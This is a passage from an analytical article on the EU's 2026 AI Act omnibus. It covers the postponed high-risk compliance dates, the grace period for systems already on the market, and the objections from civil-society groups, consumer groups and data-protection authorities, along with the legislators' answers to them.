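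The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system that only assists users or makes a product run more efficiently doesn't count as having a safety function, although it may still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

### Six days to spare

The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. They signed the law on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). EU laws enter into force 20 days after publication unless they set another date. Waiting 20 days would have been too late, so the legislators chose the third day after publication, "as a matter of urgency", and the omnibus entered into force on 27 July.

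Without the delay, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, before any harmonised standard had legal effect. New hiring software would have had to meet every requirement from that day, and employers using it would have had duties of their own. Most systems already on the market had a grace period, and the rules for Annex I products were not due to apply for another year.

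The process took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to publication, compared with the 20-month average that DIGITALEUROPE had cited. Legislators narrowly avoided needing a separate bill. Finland had said in February that companies needed to know the new dates well before August, and it opposed adding new banned practices to the bill because they might slow it down. The final law still added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. After the May deal, companies had about twelve weeks in which they could be fairly confident of the delay, but those due to comply in August had no legal guarantee of it until late July.

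### What the final text says

Under the amended Article 113, Annex III systems must comply with Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III from 2 December 2027, and Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. These dates are 16 and 12 months later, respectively, than those in the original Act. They apply without a Commission decision, even if the standards are late.

The delay has one exception, Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish classification guidelines. This exception deals with the problem Denmark had noticed, but it doesn't give Denmark the six months' notice it wanted, and the guidelines were already late.

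The legislators explain the dates in recital 40. They cite delays in producing standards, common specifications and guidance, and in setting up national authorities, and conclude that the extra costs of starting in August 2026 could not be justified.

Only the rest of the recital still links the rules to the support for them. It keeps the second draft's sentence calling timely support "important" (Estonia had proposed "essential"). Under a sentence that was not in the second draft, the Commission "should ensure" that support measures are in place in due time, to provide legal certainty and avoid further delays. That sentence was probably added after the third draft, since Cyprus's note on that draft lists no change to the recital.

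A recital helps courts and authorities interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. The omnibus does set deadlines for other Commission work, such as guidelines for Annex I products by 1 August 2027 and guidance on monitoring after sale by 2 September 2027. But it sets no deadline for the standards, which were the main reason for the delay.

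## What did critics of the delay object to, and were they answered?

Civil-society groups opposed a delay before the Commission had proposed one, so their earliest objections were to any postponement of the rules. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), sent in July 2025 with 52 signatories, rejected "any attempt to delay or re-open the AI Act" and asked the Commission to focus on enforcement.

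A larger coalition protested on 13 November 2025, six days before the Commission published its proposal. ENAR's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025) counts 127 civil-society organisations and unions, while the copy of the letter in EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025) lists 133. They wanted the Commission to stop reopening the AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's general data protection law) and several other digital laws. They also objected to a delay they had heard was planned for penalties for selling dangerous AI systems. They did not discuss the high-risk dates or the trigger, so the letter is not evidence of how they would have ranked one form of delay against another.

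BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, opposed both the delay and the trigger. In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 5 February, it complained that consumers would be exposed for longer and would not know when their protection would start. Banks had made nearly the same complaint about the start date a month earlier, for the opposite reason. If there was to be an extension, BEUC wanted it to be "unconditional, strictly limited in time, and non-renewable". Cyprus had removed the trigger from the Council's draft two weeks before the paper was published, so BEUC was on course to get the first two of these demands.

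The fixed dates did not satisfy the critics. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi and eight other groups, including Access Now and Amnesty International, jointly urged the Parliament to vote the deal down. They welcomed the survival of some provisions, such as the fundamental rights impact assessment, but did not list the removal of the trigger among the gains. They argued that the new dates did not solve the problem of legal certainty because companies still had to prepare, and that guidance, properly funded authorities and "a clear implementation timeline" would have helped.

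That last item is a little unfair, since two unconditional dates are a clear timeline. But it's easy to see why the groups gave the Council no credit. Removing the trigger gave companies certainty, but for job applicants it only ruled out an earlier start.

### The data protection authorities

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, took a milder position. After the Commission formally consulted them, they adopted *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* on 20 January 2026.

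They accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective" and not fully under the Commission's control. They were still "sincerely concerned" about fundamental rights, given how fast AI was changing. They asked the Parliament and the Council to do four things:

- assess whether a "moveable deadline" would itself undermine legal certainty;
- consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency;
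- take into account that the delay would exempt more systems already on the market;
- keep any delay as short as possible, with help from everyone involved and the Commission above all.

EDPB and EDPS (2026) repeated the second and fourth requests in their press release the next day.

The Council dealt with the first request by dropping the trigger. It probably wasn't responding to the opinion, because the first Cypriot draft is dated only two days later. The law doesn't grant the other three requests. It postpones the duties on companies as a group, exempts more existing systems and uses the longest delay the Commission had proposed.

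The request about transparency deserved a better answer. The case for the delay was that companies lacked standards, guidance and assessors, but an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is helping to rank them. The employer does need to know whether the software is high-risk, and the guidelines on that were late, though there was little doubt about a plain CV-sorter. Legislators could have kept the original deadline for the duty to inform people and the Article 6 definitions it depends on, and postponed only the engineering requirements. BEUC asked for much the same thing as a minimum. It came closer to getting what it wanted on AI-generated content, where providers of systems already on sale got only four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks.

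### The grace period

The most concrete objection concerns Article 111(2), which exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties start. The original Act set the cut-off for this exemption at 2 August 2026. The omnibus moves the cut-off to the new start dates, so the delay also exempts more systems.

According to recital 39, the exemption covers a "type and model" of system, not just the individual copies already sold. A provider that lawfully sold or put into service one unit before the cut-off can keep selling more units of the same model, with no extra duties or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

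A company that first sells a CV-ranking tool in November 2027, a few weeks before the Annex III rules start, can sell the unchanged tool to a new customer in 2029 without ever having done the risk management, bias checks or conformity assessment that the AI Act requires. Article 111(2) exempts "operators", a term that includes deployers, so on a plain reading the Act doesn't require the employer that buys the tool in 2029 to assign trained people to oversee it or to tell applicants about it. Under the original date, the rules would already have applied for fifteen months when the tool was first sold, and the provider would have had to comply from that first sale.

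A competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 must meet every requirement. EDRi called this a "counter-productive incentive" to sell before the deadline. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), one of the groups behind the joint position, thought providers would probably rush non-compliant systems to market.

How much this matters depends on how long a product stays the same. A significant design change after the cut-off brings in all the duties, and few software companies leave a product alone for years. A vendor that regularly rebuilds its ranking model would probably lose the exemption fairly soon. However, the rule also gives vendors a reason not to make large improvements, including ones that would make the tool fairer. The threshold is also unclear, because the article refers to "significant changes" while one sentence of the recital requires the design to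 remain "unchanged". Fixing a small bug is presumably safe, but changes between a bug fix and a new model are harder to classify.

For Annex I products, the start of the duties moved by one year, but the cut-off for the exemption moved by two. The duties were due to start in August 2027, but the old cut-off of August 2026 applied to these products as well, so a medical device first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply from that August. Both dates are now 2 August 2028.

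Nobody can yet tell whether the rush that ECNL predicted is happening, and this may stay hard to tell. The Commission would set up the EU's public register of high-risk systems only in the second half of 2027, according to *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026). Exempt systems have no duty to register, so the register probably won't show how many exist.

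Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A welfare office's risk-scoring system from 2027 has less than three years of exemption left when the rules start, while the exemption for a private employer's hiring tool has no time limit. Spain proposed applying the 2030 date to all high-risk systems, but the final law keeps it only for those intended for public authorities. Under Spain's proposal, the CV-ranking tool from November 2027 would have had to comply by August 2030 or leave the market. That would have removed most of the advantage of launching early and still given the provider more than two and a half years to comply.

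The data protection authorities had already objected to exempting existing systems in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The omnibus legislators clarified the exemption in providers' favour. According to Recital 39, they did so to give providers enough time, but that explains a temporary exemption better than a permanent one.

### Does other law protect people in the meantime?

Critics mainly objected that people will be hired, refused credit or investigated with the help of these systems before the duties apply. Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups, cited the scoring of job applicants as an example in its first reaction to the proposal. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* named workplaces, public services, health, education, policing, migration and the courts.

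The obvious reply to critics is that high-risk systems are still regulated before December 2027. The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, including to systems in the grace period, and the omnibus leaves data protection law in force. This reply is stronger in some areas than in others.

- **Hiring.** The Act bans emotion recognition at work, and EU equality law forbids discriminatory hiring whether or not software is involved. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, but an employer can often avoid that restriction by having a recruiter make a real choice from the ranked list. A rejected applicant who suspects bias has to find some evidence of it first, and may not know that software was used.
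- **Credit.** Borrowers are better off. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on it. A newer consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets borrowers ask for an explanation and a human review.
- **Policing.** The Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality, and it tightly limits live face recognition in public places. Searching recorded footage for a face is mostly a high-risk use, so the postponed duties were meant to govern it. Police have their own EU data protection directive, under which governments can restrict what they tell the people concerned.

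Other law covers some of the same harms, but most of it is enforced after a decision, when somebody complains or an authority investigates. The postponed rules were meant to make the provider test its data and document the system before anyone used the system. Very little other law requires this, and the gap looks smallest for credit and largest for policing.

BEUC added that even the bans are hard to enforce without the transparency duties, because people can't challenge a practice they don't know about. This is convincing for software that works in the background, such as a tool that scores people, but less so for practices people can notice in other ways, such as cameras in a public square.

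Another reply is that the rules would not have provided much protection in August 2026, since several countries had no authority to enforce them. This has some merit, but many companies obey a law before anyone inspects them. Austria's plan to keep the duties and postpone the fines would have relied on companies doing so.

The reply also depends on data protection law staying as it is. Alongside the AI omnibus, the Commission proposed a second bill, the Data Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. In May 2026, with that bill still under negotiation, ECNL warned that it would narrow the definition of personal data. A company could then claim that the data in its system wasn't personal because the company itself couldn't identify anyone. If this change passes before December 2027, people will have less protection from the law that was supposed to cover them during the delay.

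### Did the delay reward the people who caused it?

The July 2025 letter called it "especially regrettable" that companies were asking for a delay because of missing standards, since industry was mainly responsible for the standards being late. BEUC made the same charge in February 2026.

The evidence that industry slowed the drafting is thin. The July signatories pointed to criticism that industry had too much influence over the drafting, but a group can dominate a committee without slowing it down. BEUC supports the charge by citing the July letter, which it had itself signed. The drafting committee had explained the slow pace differently, though it had little reason to accuse its own members. The Commission also shares some responsibility, because its final request came late. The small firms that were waiting for the standards can hardly be blamed for the slow pace.

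A narrower version of the complaint holds up better. BEUC warned that reopening the Act would undermine the work of businesses that had already prepared. A company that was ready for August 2026 had paid for documentation and testing that its competitors could now put off for 16 months, or avoid for longer by using the grace period. BEUC also pointed out that industry was not united behind the delay, and cited the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies. (Its members earn money from conformity assessments, so they had an interest in an early start.)

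The law does nothing for companies that prepared on time. Any postponement would have disadvantaged them, though a shorter one would have done so less.

### The missing assessment and the precedent

Four months before the Commission published its proposal, the July signatories had asked for a full impact assessment and a public consultation. They got no impact assessment, and the open call for evidence closed five weeks before the proposal was published, so respondents had no text to comment on. ECNL objected that the Commission had mainly invited companies to its "reality check" meetings on the omnibus, and that the Advisory Forum, which the AI Act created so that outside groups could advise on how the law is applied, still didn't exist in May 2026.

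The Commission defended the amendments as technical, which is a poor description of a 16-month delay to the main part of the law. The legislators' reason, that starting on time would cost too much, is a judgement about costs and benefits, but they had no estimate of how much the delay would harm the people the rules protect. The critics didn't produce one either. This objection went unanswered, and an assessment now would come too late to affect the choice.

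EDRi was more worried about the precedent. It argued that if companies can get rules reopened before they apply, implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena". In one small example, DIGITALEUROPE and its allies had already cited the 2025 delay to sustainability reporting as a model when they asked for a quick delay to the AI Act.

BEUC demanded that the extension be "non-renewable" to prevent further delays. The legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid such delays, but they could not guarantee this, because another EU law can always move the dates again.

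### The opposite complaint

Some critics thought the omnibus did too little. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued on 1 September that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems in particular. On this view the omnibus was a chance to fix that, and its changes were "more cosmetic than real". Brussels had only bought itself more time. (Raposo puts the Annex III delay at seventeen months, and EDRi and ECNL put it at 15. From 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 is sixteen.)

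This is a fair description for a company that sells hiring software. In December 2027, the company will face nearly the same requirements it would have faced in August 2026, including those on risk management, data, documentation and oversight. If it is small, it can use a simplified quality management system, an option the Act had limited to firms with fewer than ten staff. The omnibus also extends several concessions for small firms to companies with up to 750 employees.

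The changes are harder to call "cosmetic" for industrial products, because they took machinery makers out of the Act's main regime and may cut overlapping duties for other manufacturers. EDRi considered the machinery change a dangerous carve-out, partly because machinery law isn't designed to address problems such as bias or worker monitoring.

Postponing the remaining duties could not settle whether they are excessive. The chief executives had wanted a pause partly so that the EU could simplify the rules before they applied. For Annex III systems, they got most of the pause but little of the simplification, so a company that found the requirements too heavy in 2025 has the same reason to lobby against them before December 2027.
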